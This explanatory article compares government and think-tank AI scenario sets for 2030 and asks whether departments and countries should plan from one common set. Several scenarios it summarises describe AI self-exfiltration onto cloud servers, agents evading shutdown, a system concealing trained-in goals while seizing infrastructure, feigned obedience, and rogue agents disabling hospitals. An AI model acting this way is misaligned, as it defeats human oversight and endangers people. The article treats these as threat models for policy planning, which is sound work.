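# Shared scenario sets in international AI governance

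## What a scenario set is and how one is made

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting, named accounts of how the future might go. Planners build these accounts from one list of uncertainties and use them together. Companies and governments have used scenario sets for about half a century. Since 2023, several governments and international bodies have made them for artificial intelligence, mostly with 2030 as the end date.

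Officials who discuss "advanced AI" often have different futures in mind. An official in a labour ministry may picture a few large firms whose software takes over office work. Someone in a cybersecurity agency may picture models that anyone can download and use for crime, while a finance official expects the AI boom to fade. All three can sign a paper on preparing for advanced AI and then fund largely unrelated preparations. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, includes versions of these futures among its five scenarios. A scenario set becomes shared when two or more departments or governments agree to plan or talk from it. Advocates hope that sharing a set will reveal early on where officials' expectations differ.

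### Scenarios, forecasts and tests

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners use it to test plans rather than to predict the future. A forecast estimates what will happen. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's manual for civil servants, explains that forecasting models usually project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods. Scenario writers allow for change in the system itself. The two methods can work together. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, recommends scenarios partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

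*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual criteria for scenarios from the literature. A scenario should be plausible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it should challenge what the organisation already expects. The scenarios in a set should differ in structure instead of being variations on one base case. "Plausible" here means only that the events could happen, not that they are likely.

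Scenarios are built from critical uncertainties, which are factors that planners judge both very important and very hard to predict. To find them, GO-Science has workshop participants plot every driver of change on a chart by importance and certainty. The important but uncertain drivers go into the scenarios, while those that are important and certain need action now.

The main use of a scenario set is the stress test, which checks how a policy or institution would fare in each scenario. In GO-Science's version, each group takes one scenario, imagines that it has come about, and marks every policy option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. A hypothetical national retraining scheme for office workers might be robust in a scenario of rapid automation and redundant in one where AI has fallen short of expectations. Options that are robust in every scenario can go ahead, while those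 that work only in some become contingency plans. To know when to activate these plans, planners agree in advance on signposts, which are observable events that suggest one scenario is becoming more likely. For example, two consecutive years of falling employment among junior accountants might be a signpost for the automation scenario.

A future-world scenario describes the general state of the world at a date. One example is Slow Burn, from GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the successor to the 2023 set. In it, progress has slowed by 2030, people use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. An incident scenario describes one event that calls for a response. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable in existence)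 that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can start planning for that immediately by asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and which legal powers would let it shut the machines down. Slow Burn doesn't raise such specific questions, though it may be more useful for planning a ten-year skills budget.

The same incident can happen in several future worlds. When Mengesha and colleagues compared their own library of incidents with the five worlds of the UK's 2026 set, every incident fitted at least two of them. Officials often work through an incident in a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which they play out their responses as the scenario unfolds. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency, in its *Exercise Descriptions*, describes the purpose of these exercises as generating discussion about a hypothetical emergency.

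### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the air force, turned the scenario into a planning tool in the 1950s. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, borrowed the idea for business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls that his team's first attempt combined two uncertainties about France, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the state would liberalise the oil market. The four resulting scenarios suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack and Edward Newland then developed the method at Shell's central offices by studying the actors behind the numbers. They noticed that no oil exporter had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the revenue, so the countries able to pump more had little reason to. In September 1972 they showed Shell's top management a family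 of scenarios with an oil supply disruption in 1975. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, but Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the scenarios. A history of the method in Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that it was never really about predicting the future. Wack himself complained that combining obvious uncertainties helps planners understand a system but seldom helps managers decide anything. GO-Science's AI scenarios begin with that kind of combination.

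### How GO-Science built its 2023 set

GO-Science built the set quickly to inform the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and rounds of peer review.

The team began with 27 specific uncertainties, including whether AI systems would improve themselves and whether countries would bring supply chains home. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI systems are, who owns and has access to them, how safe they are, how much people and businesses use them, and the geopolitical context.

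GO-Science wrote two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties. For capability, the low outcome is gradual improvement, with systems still limited to "call and response" under human oversight. The high outcome is an initial artificial general intelligence that acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. GO-Science concedes that a two-way split is unrealistic but defends it as the only way to keep the number of combinations manageable. The split produces 32 combinations (2⁵).

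The team next tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the final five were the ones that seemed sufficiently diverse and interesting. GO-Science then wrote the narratives and restored the detail, replacing the extremes with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
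|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Openness of access** | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Safety** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Level of use** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| **Global cooperation** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, no scenario scores above 3 on global cooperation, so officials can't use this set to test how a policy would fare after a successful AI treaty. The set has also become dated, as GO-Science warned it might. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing AI systems as increasingly autonomous agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human help, so capabilities had already passed the low end of the 2023 capability axis.

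### The consistency check

Analysts rule out inconsistent scenarios using general morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, according to *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015). *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes the procedure. The analysts list the variables that matter and give each a few possible values. They then judge whether each pair of values from different variables could exist together, and discard any full combination that contains a rejected pair.

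Suppose a small grid has three uncertainties with two outcomes each: progress in AI is slow or fast, the leading models belong to a few firms or are open to anyone, and most office jobs survive or most disappear. That makes eight possible worlds and twelve pairs of outcomes to judge.

| | A few firms | Open to anyone | Most jobs survive | Most jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | yes | yes | yes | no |
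| **Fast progress** | yes | disputed | yes | yes |
| **A few firms** | | | yes | yes |
| **Open to anyone** | | | yes | yes |

The "no" is based on the assumption that systems which cannot do most office work will not replace most office workers. It removes two of the eight worlds, one with a few firms and one with open models, leaving six. In the disputed cell, some experts would strike out the pair, arguing that fast progress costs so much that only a few rich firms could pay for it. That would leave four worlds. Others would reply that someone may release or steal a leading model. In 2023 GO-Science kept the equivalent pair in its scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scores 5 on both capability and access. If its experts had rejected that pair, the scenario would have been removed before anyone could vote for it.

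A few judgements of this kind can eliminate most of the combinations. In a field of five two-way uncertainties, each rejected pair rules out eight of the 32 combinations, and as few as four rejections can reduce the 32 to 13. The method saves more labour in larger fields. Ritchey mentions one with seven variables of six values each, which has 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs to judge, and reports that the check typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of a field.

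Ritchey also distinguishes three grounds for rejecting a pair. Some pairs contradict each other logically. Others are conceivable but highly improbable on the evidence, such as slow progress with mass job loss. Analysts may exclude a pair because of a norm, though Ritchey wants them to do this carefully and label it clearly. Experts can also disagree about a cell because they use a word differently, as when one takes "open" to mean free to download and another takes it to mean cheap to use. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey 2015) lists two purposes for the check, weeding out incompatible combinations and testing the clarity of the concepts. The second may be more valuable for departments that want to understand each other, but it helps only those who take part in the discussion, because a department that receives the finished set gets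 the five stories without the arguments.

### Why the sets leave out probabilities and home policy

Scenario sets usually carry no probabilities. GO-Science excludes estimates of likelihood from its 2026 set because, it argues, more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. This view gets some support from a tournament on existential risks, cited by Convergence Analysis, in which skilled forecasters and subject experts debated for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and still did not converge on AI. A further, practical worry is that if a set put 60 per cent on one scenario, many readers would treat it as the forecast and skip the rest.

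Without probabilities, a scenario set is harder to use for dividing a budget. A strategy that works in every scenario needs no probabilities, but as Convergence Analysis observes, a given strategy is more likely to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the user has to judge which scenarios are likelier. Mengesha and colleagues, who leave weights out of their own method, admit that if users don't make this judgement, the make-up of the scenario library determines the weights. They warn of this with the US National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which, out of 15, concerned terrorism. The list of emergency capabilities that officials derived from them also leaned towards terrorism. The 2023 UK set is less skewed, but three of its five scenarios score 4 or 5 on capability, so an official who counts the scenarios in which a policy succeeds gives highly capable AI a weight of 60 per cent without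 arguing for it. The consistency check also already involves judgements of likelihood, because rejecting a pair on the evidence means judging it highly improbable.

GO-Science also wrote its scenarios "policy off", with no new interventions by the UK government. This is sensible, because a team cannot use a scenario to find out whether Britain needs a licensing law if the scenario already contains one. But the choice makes every scenario in the 2023 set difficult, and GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures. GO-Science considers it implausible that the UK would do nothing before 2030, so the scenarios are too pessimistic to be read as forecasts. Users must also work out how a policy would change the scenario they are testing it in.

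Leaving a government's own policy out of a scenario set becomes awkward when other governments use the same set. American export controls and Chinese industrial strategy are background conditions in a British set, but they are the decisions that officials in Washington or Beijing need to test. Governments that want to share a set would have to agree whose policy to leave out. If they leave out everyone's, little remains of an uncertainty such as global cooperation, which consists largely of what governments do.

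### Who shares a set with whom

How much this matters depends on who is sharing the scenarios. Departments within one government have a common superior who can tell them all to use the same set. The UK's 2026 scenarios are meant to be used this way, as a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking". Departments differ mainly in their mandates, the tasks and powers that law or government gives to a department, agency or international body. A labour ministry and a cybersecurity agency may accept the same picture of 2030 and still have authority over different parts of it.

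No authority sits above allied governments, but they are used to sharing information with each other. Mengesha and colleagues argue that allies could share a library of incident scenarios without the difficulties of classification, because it contains threat models and no intelligence. A future-world set is harder for an ally to reuse. GO-Science wrote its own mainly around the implications for the UK, so an ally would have to redo much of that work.

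Rival countries, above all the United States and China, have reason to hide which futures they fear and to suspect each other's choice of scenarios, so it matters whether their talks are official. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts from those countries, who can explore a scenario without committing anyone to it but need officials to take up whatever they agree on.

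## The AI scenario sets governments can now draw on

A government that wants a ready-made scenario set for AI can choose from at least five, most with a time horizon of 2030. Their authors know each other's work. Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the set that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2026, also advised on the British set. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who led the Canadian set, used to head strategic foresight at the OECD. Some of the futures are similar across the sets, but others share a name or a theme and would still lead a finance ministry or a security agency to prepare for quite different things.

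### Who made them and what standing they have

The UK's June 2026 set has the strongest official backing. GO-Science wrote it with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and with the science and technology ministry. Thirteen government bodies sent people to the workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The set is meant to be a common baseline, but the report states at the start that it is "not a statement of policy", and no department has to use it.

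The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, published its set of AI scenarios as a working paper in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) describes four ways AI capabilities could develop and warns readers not to report them as the official view of the OECD or its members. Its acknowledgements thank nine national delegations for their contributions, including Brazil, India and the UK but not the United States. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has since used the four trajectories to discuss where AI might stand in 2030. An earlier OECD paper, *Futures of Global AI Governance*, served as background for a meeting of the organisation's Global Strategy Group in October 2024.

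The Canadian set comes from a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out the five scenarios the group considered and summarises what participants said about them. Participants could comment on a draft, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota present the conclusions as their own.

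The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios in *The future of AI* in July 2025. The report has no official standing, but CFG wrote it for policymakers, with particular attention to Europe.

### What each set varies

GO-Science largely kept its method from 2023 but separated job losses from adoption, because AI's effect on employment doesn't depend only on how widely people use it. The new set therefore has six critical uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

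| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **Distribution and model access** | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Security** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Adoption** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Labour displacement** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Global cooperation** | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are approximate. Those given here come from the scenario narratives, but different scores appear elsewhere: an annex to the same report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, and a chart puts Augmented Growth at about 4 for cooperation. The ends of the scale also need careful reading, since a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in 2026.

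Slow Burn and Open Frontier share that lowest level of capability. In both, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but remains weak at open-ended work. They differ mainly in who has the technology. In Open Frontier, the best open-weight models (whose files anyone can download and run) have nearly caught up with the leading commercial models, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of agents, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

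Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are another pair with equal capability, in which AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, firms automate the jobs, and only half of the people displaced find new work. This pair may be the most useful part of the set for a labour ministry, since it shows that the same technology can produce a boom or recession-level unemployment.

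Augmented Growth also partly fills the 2023 set's gap on international cooperation, but its score of 5 represents only modest cooperation. The EU and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States) share safety standards, while compliance elsewhere is partial and hard to confirm. The set still contains no scenario in which Washington and Beijing have a working agreement.

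Hobbs and colleagues vary only capability. They rate AI on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level and the best systems of late 2024 reached 2 or 3 on each. Their four trajectories are:

- **Progress Stalls.** The ratings hardly change by 2030. AI completes software tasks that take an expert about four hours, with even odds of success. The evaluation group METR had already measured 12 hours by February 2026, according to figures GO-Science cites.
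- **Progress Slows.** AI handles well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and people check the important decisions.
- **Progress Continues.** AI can do many professional tasks that take a month, within bounds that people set.
- **Progress Accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategic goals. Robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

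Each trajectory has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly. In one variant of Progress Slows, for example, robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light while everything else stays as in the main scenario. Hobbs and colleagues leave out who owns AI and what happens to jobs, so a ministry has to supply those details itself. They treat regulation, investment and geopolitics as influences on the pace of progress and refer readers to the 2024 OECD paper for more.

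That earlier paper uses a grid of AI safety against inclusion, meaning how widely countries and people share in AI. The two OECD papers fit together fairly well, since each covers what the other omits. But combining four trajectories with the four corners of the grid gives 16 scenarios, far too many for a workshop. The British team avoided this by choosing the combinations itself, so anyone who uses the British set also accepts those choices. One is to assume that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but none of its five scenarios shows that.

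CFG bases its five scenarios on two variables, which are whether AI that automates its own research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. The scenarios, which include Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy and Take-off, are stories with specific dates and invented companies, and each has two endings. In one ending of Plateau, the AI boom collapses in 2027 and cheap, modest tools spread through daily life. In the other, a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and automated hacking overwhelms retailers and local governments. In Big AI, Europe either builds competitive models of its own or faces American firms that threaten to withdraw.

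### How the Ottawa set divides superintelligence

Cass-Beggs and da Mota build their scenarios from three variables. Capabilities may stall, plateau, keep growing fast, accelerate or grow exponentially. People may or may not be able to control the systems reliably. The frontier may belong to many actors, to a few (such as one project each in the United States and China) or to one. From the resulting 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), they picked five because these could raise new and neglected security questions, and they deliberately favoured extreme cases. Superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability in most or all cognitive tasks, appears in six of the 30 combinations and three of the five scenarios.

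The other two scenarios are AI Stall and Precarious Precipice. In AI Stall, capabilities barely improve but use spreads widely. In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at a growing share of computer work, its users can mostly control it, and one discovery might be enough to reach human-level AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't give human-level AI its own scenario because they expect that stage to be brief. Whoever had one such system could run many copies of it at high speed and soon have a superintelligence.

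They then divide the superintelligence scenarios by whether people can control it. If nobody can, the scenario is Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence), however many such systems exist, because a fight between rogue systems would be unlikely to put people back in charge. If two or more actors control superintelligence, the scenario is Hypercompetition and the main danger is war. If only one does, it is Hyperpower and the main danger is tyranny. The authors think human control of a superintelligence is highly unlikely on short timelines, but they include it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

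This division is useful because a remedy for one scenario can make another more likely. Helping one trusted government get far ahead would reduce the risk of Hypercompetition but increase the risk of Hyperpower. Spreading the technology among rivals would do the reverse, and neither approach helps if the systems are uncontrollable. For Rogue ASI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend international cooperation to stop anyone from building such a system. A set with one scenario for all very advanced AI would make these conflicts easier to miss.

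Officials worked through the scenarios at a discussion in Ottawa. The group on AI Stall concluded that adoption would transform national security even without better models. The group on Precarious Precipice worried that people would forget how to do critical work by hand. Participants who considered two rival governments with superintelligence feared that a wrong guess about who was ahead could provoke a pre-emptive attack, and wanted the rivals to agree on ways to share information. On Rogue ASI, participants discussed destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, which they acknowledged would cause mass starvation.

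Participants discussed two versions of Hyperpower with the same technology, one with the United States in control and one with China. In the American version, they saw nuclear confrontation as the first risk, perhaps because an adversary would strike before the gap grew too large, but also debated what problems the system might solve. In the Chinese version, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several took comfort in the United States being Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to be on the United States' good side. Chinese officials would presumably rank the two versions the other way round, so a scenario set meant for both countries would need a version of Hyperpower that doesn't treat one side's victory as the safe outcome.

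It is harder to tell whether the day improved anyone's understanding. Several participants said it was the first time such a mix of people had discussed these topics together, and one remarked that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". That is encouraging, but a meeting without scenarios might have achieved as much. The published summary uses "some" or "several" for the participants who held a view, without counts, and the workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying speakers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the intelligence officials' and researchers' views moved closer during the day.

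### One situation, several answers

To test whether the sets match, we can invent a situation and look for it in each. Suppose that in March 2029 AI agents can finish office projects that would take a person a month, but people still set the goals. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing. A model that anyone can download is a few months behind the best commercial systems. Unemployment has hardly risen. Twice in a year, agents that escaped their operators' control have shut down hospital networks, and governments have not agreed on common standards in response. The prime minister's office asks which scenario the country is in.

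With the British set, a labour ministry would probably choose Augmented Growth as the closest scenario, because both the capability and the state of the job market fit. A cybersecurity agency would choose Open Frontier, because of the downloadable model and the rogue agents. Scoring the situation can't easily settle which is closer. One reasonable set of scores is 3 for capability, 4 for distribution, 2 for security, 3 for adoption, 2 for labour displacement and 2 for cooperation. The differences between these scores and each scenario's add up to 4 points for Open Frontier, 8 for Augmented Growth and at least 9 for the other three. But Open Frontier assumes that AI struggles with open-ended work, which isn't true in this situation. If capability counts three times as much as each of the other uncertainties, the two scenarios tie at 8. GO-Science provides no weights, so each department would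 have to choose its own.

The OECD's trajectories look easier to apply, since AI that can do month-long projects fits Progress Continues. But an official who believes that progress has been slowing since 2028 might choose Progress Slows because of its name, even though the AI in that scenario handles only hours or days of work. On the OECD's 2024 grid, the hospital failures suggest low safety. Inclusion could be high if it means access to good models, or low if it means a share in the profits or in decisions about AI.

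Among the Ottawa scenarios, Precarious Precipice comes closest. It even includes the disagreement among experts about whether progress is slowing, but it assumes that people can mostly control the systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list fast progress with poor control among their 30 combinations but wrote no scenario for it. CFG offers two candidates, Plateau and Diplomacy. Plateau's second ending includes the open model and the cyberattacks. Diplomacy begins with alarming incidents, after which governments start to cooperate, but in March 2029 nobody could yet know whether they would.

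The scenarios can be useful even when they fit poorly. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of its scenarios, and planners can still test a hospital's backup systems against all five. But the names are ambiguous when officials use them as shorthand. "We are heading for Open Frontier" could mean that good models are free, that attackers are winning or that AI has turned out weaker than expected. Two departments would understand each other better if they exchanged their six scores and discussed the ones that differ.

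### Similar names for different worlds

The confusion grows when officials use different sets. A British official and a Canadian official might agree to plan for "the slowdown scenario" when the first means GO-Science's Slow Burn and the second means AI Stall, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. In AI Stall, AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026. In Slow Burn it is substantially better, outperforming experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. Yet the weaker AI has the larger effect. AI Stall describes rapid adoption, strong growth and higher government revenues, along with serious harm from criminals and terrorists who use AI. Slow Burn describes cautious adoption, minimal economic benefit and defences that generally keep up.

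The two teams designed their slowdown scenarios to answer different questions. The Canadian team calls a near-total halt highly unrealistic but uses it to isolate the effects of existing AI spreading. The British team wanted the lowest plausible level of adoption. Both approaches are sensible, but a finance ministry preparing for a slowdown would expect weak growth and a fall in AI shares under the British scenario and a boom under the Canadian one.

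The label "fast" is just as unreliable across scenario sets. In Precarious Precipice, the Ottawa set's scenario of continued fast progress, agents complete expert tasks of several hours or days. Hobbs and colleagues use almost the same task length to describe a scenario called Progress Slows.

The British and Canadian scenario sets don't even use the same uncertainties. GO-Science's security score covers both whether AI stays under control and how well malicious people can exploit it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota count only the first as controllability. An AI agent that faithfully carries out a criminal's instructions is therefore a security failure in the British set but a controllable system in the Canadian one.

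Both the British set from GO-Science and the Brussels set from CFG include a scenario called Take-Off, in which AI progresses very rapidly as it automates AI research. The GO-Science version also specifies nearly everything else. From 2029 the leading system outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a partnership between the US government and American companies controls access to it, and China is close behind. The system acquired goals in training that it conceals while it gains control of critical infrastructure. CFG gives each of its scenarios two distinctly different endings. A department that reports having tested a policy against "Take-Off" has therefore described a full set of conditions if it used the British version, but if it used the CFG version it still has to say which ending it chose.

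The British Take-Off is also hard to place among the Ottawa scenarios. It is closest to Rogue ASI, because nobody really controls the system, but the officials living through it don't know that. They see an American lead and a Chinese challenger, so they would think they were in Hyperpower or Hypercompetition and would worry about who owns the system or about war. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect a rogue system to feign obedience at first. To choose the right scenario and response, officials would need to know that nobody controls the system, but the system is hiding this.

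The table gives the nearest matches across the four sets that have named scenarios, with the main reason each match is imperfect.

| GO-Science | Hobbs and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CFG | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Progress Stalls | AI Stall | None close | The OECD trajectory covers abilities only; the Ottawa scenario adds a boom and widespread misuse |
| Slow Burn | Progress Slows | None | Plateau, first ending | Public opposition to AI is considerable in the British scenario, while people adapt comfortably in CFG's |
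| Open Frontier | Progress Slows | None | Plateau, second ending | In CFG's ending, the US, the EU and China all ban the open release of large models |
| Augmented Growth | Progress Continues | Precarious Precipice | Diplomacy, in part | The Ottawa scenario has massive job losses in exposed occupations; CFG's has a pause in development |
| Transformation Economy | Progress Continues | Precarious Precipice | Big AI | CFG's agents manage projects of several hours, the British ones a month or more |
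| Take-Off | Progress Accelerates | Rogue ASI, though it may look like Hyperpower or Hypercompetition | Take-off | The British scenario fixes the outcome; CFG's has two endings |

The best matches are in the OECD column, where the British capability levels closely follow the upper three trajectories, in places almost word for word. Officials can therefore translate between those two sets when discussing what AI can do, but when they discuss jobs, security or the balance of power, they need to compare the underlying assumptions one by one.

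## The view that governments should plan from one common set

If officials misunderstand each other because they plan from different scenario sets, giving them all the same one is the obvious remedy. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, proposes this for the departments of a single government. She wants the 2026 set to be a "shared baseline" that makes long-term planning more consistent across government. GO-Science kept the scenarios broad so that every policy area could start from them, and it asks each team to work out what the scenarios would mean for its own work.

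Inconsistent planning can be expensive. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, welfare spending rises while income tax revenue falls. A labour ministry might plan for this and design a large retraining scheme, while the finance ministry plans for the boom in Augmented Growth and sets no money aside. Each plan is sensible on its own assumptions, and nobody may notice the funding gap until people lose their jobs. If both ministries plan from one set of scenarios, a minister can ask each what it would do in Transformation Economy and discover the gap years earlier.

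Supporters of a common set make four claims. Officials who use the same scenario names don't have to translate between sets. Common assumptions make plans comparable, including the plans of different countries. Governments can agree on what to do if a scenario comes about without agreeing on how likely it is. A set is also politically easy to adopt, because nobody who adopts it has to endorse a forecast.

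### The argument across borders

Proposals for sharing a set between countries are more cautious than McLean's. GO-Science says only that it hopes other governments will find its scenarios valuable. The Centre for Future Generations offers policymakers its own five as "reference scenarios". The OECD's *AI's potential futures* urges governments to invest more in foresight on AI but doesn't ask them to use the same scenarios.

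In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) describe a shared, science-based picture of AI's risks as an important first step towards collective action. They write that in fields such as climate change and radiation protection, shared understanding was necessary for progress but didn't guarantee cooperation.

Drawing on an expert workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single institution can produce such a picture. Wide participation gives a report legitimacy but slows it down, and peer review makes it rigorous but leaves out the newest data, much of which AI companies keep to themselves. They therefore recommend two reports. Governments would help write one through the United Nations over several years, covering AI's benefits as well as its risks. Independent scientists would write the other every year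 and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Both now exist in some form. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, though its 40 members serve as individual experts, not government delegates. Bengio's group has continued the International AI Safety Report.

A scientific assessment can give governments measurements they all accept, such as the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete today. Scenarios address questions that the evidence doesn't settle, so two governments that accept the same assessment may still want to explore different uncertainties. Pouget and colleagues' argument therefore supports common evidence more strongly than common scenarios.

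Their concern about speed applies to scenarios too. The UN's climate panel, whose member governments approve each summary line by line, typically takes five to seven years to produce a report. If governments had begun negotiating a set of AI scenarios for 2030 at that pace in 2026, they would publish it between 2031 and 2033. To be ready in time, a common set would have to come from a small team that other governments chose to follow.

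### What common names save

A common scenario set can reduce the number of translations needed. If eight departments each have their own set, they need 28 translations for every pair to understand each other (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If each department translates its set into a common one, they need only eight. With three departments, both methods take three translations. The OECD's 38 members would need 703 translations between pairs, or 38 into a common set.

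Departments could also avoid translations by dropping their own scenario sets, but many would be reluctant to do so. The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* says that many British departments have their own futures or horizon-scanning teams. Those teams know what their ministers need to plan for.

Officials might settle on one scenario set without being ordered to, and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, suggests why. Schelling asked people to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York but couldn't contact them to arrange a time or place. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have served just as well, but each person expected the other to think of that one. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and a scenario set could become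 one if it were prominent enough. An official who needed a quick way to describe a world of cheap, open models would then say "Open Frontier", expecting colleagues to know the term.

Focal points matter most where people can't simply agree on a choice or receive an instruction. Departments within one government can do both, so Schelling's idea applies better to allied governments. But allies have at least five AI sets to choose from, and none is as obvious as Grand Central. They also need scenario names to mean the same thing to everyone, since two officials could agree to plan for "Take-Off" while one has the British version in mind and the other has CFG's.

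The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer explained how people can cooperate even when they understand a shared thing differently. Their 1989 study was of a natural history museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century, where biologists worked with amateur collectors and trappers who had different reasons for caring about animals. They all used maps of California with the same state outline, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things like these, which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but fixed enough for all the groups to recognise.

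A scenario name can work like the outline of California, with each department filling in its own details. A labour ministry can add wages and vacancies to Open Frontier while a cybersecurity agency adds attacks, and the two can still hold a useful meeting about it. But the museum also needed collectors to complete a standard form for each animal, which made a trapper's catch usable as scientific evidence. The nearest equivalent to that form in the British set is the list of six scores, so departments need to share the scores as well as the names.

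Translating through a common set also loses information. GO-Science's security score covers both loss of control and criminal misuse, so an agency that receives a score of 2 can't tell which problem the sending agency found. Going through a common set also takes two translations, and even if each preserves nine in ten assumptions, only about eight in ten remain after both. Two ministries that work together every week may do better translating directly between their own sets.

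The common set also changes. GO-Science replaced its first set 14 months after publishing it, with new names and different scores. Open Frontier's closest predecessor is AI "Wild West", but its capability score is 1 instead of 3. Take-Off is based mainly on Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, but the safety score fell from 4 to 1. A department that tested a policy against the older scenario, in which AI was mostly safe, would have to test it again. GO-Science does publish a table of these changes, so departments don't each have to work them out.

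### Whether plans become comparable

British research on AI and jobs shows why common assumptions would help. In *AI Skills for Life and Work*, Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio (2026) project that jobs directly involving AI will grow from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million in 2035. The UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT) supported their research, but they used a different group of scenarios: Automation, Technological Opportunities and Human-Centric. They judged Technological Opportunities the most plausible because in it technology both destroys and creates jobs, and they rejected Automation because it considers only the losses.

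If a skills department plans from Technological Opportunities and a benefits department plans from GO-Science's much gloomier Transformation Economy, their budgets will differ. A minister who compares the totals can't tell how much of the difference comes from policy and how much from the choice of scenario. Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio could hardly have used the British set, since they finished in March 2025, a month before GO-Science published it.

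Adopting one set would remove part of the ambiguity, but departments would still have to attach the same numbers to it. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, AI pushes unemployment to "recession-era levels". British unemployment peaked at about 12 per cent in 1984 and at about 8.5 per cent in 2011, and either could count as a recession level. In a workforce of 30 million, the difference is about a million people. Banking supervisors avoid this problem in their stress tests by prescribing figures, such as an unemployment rate, along with the story.

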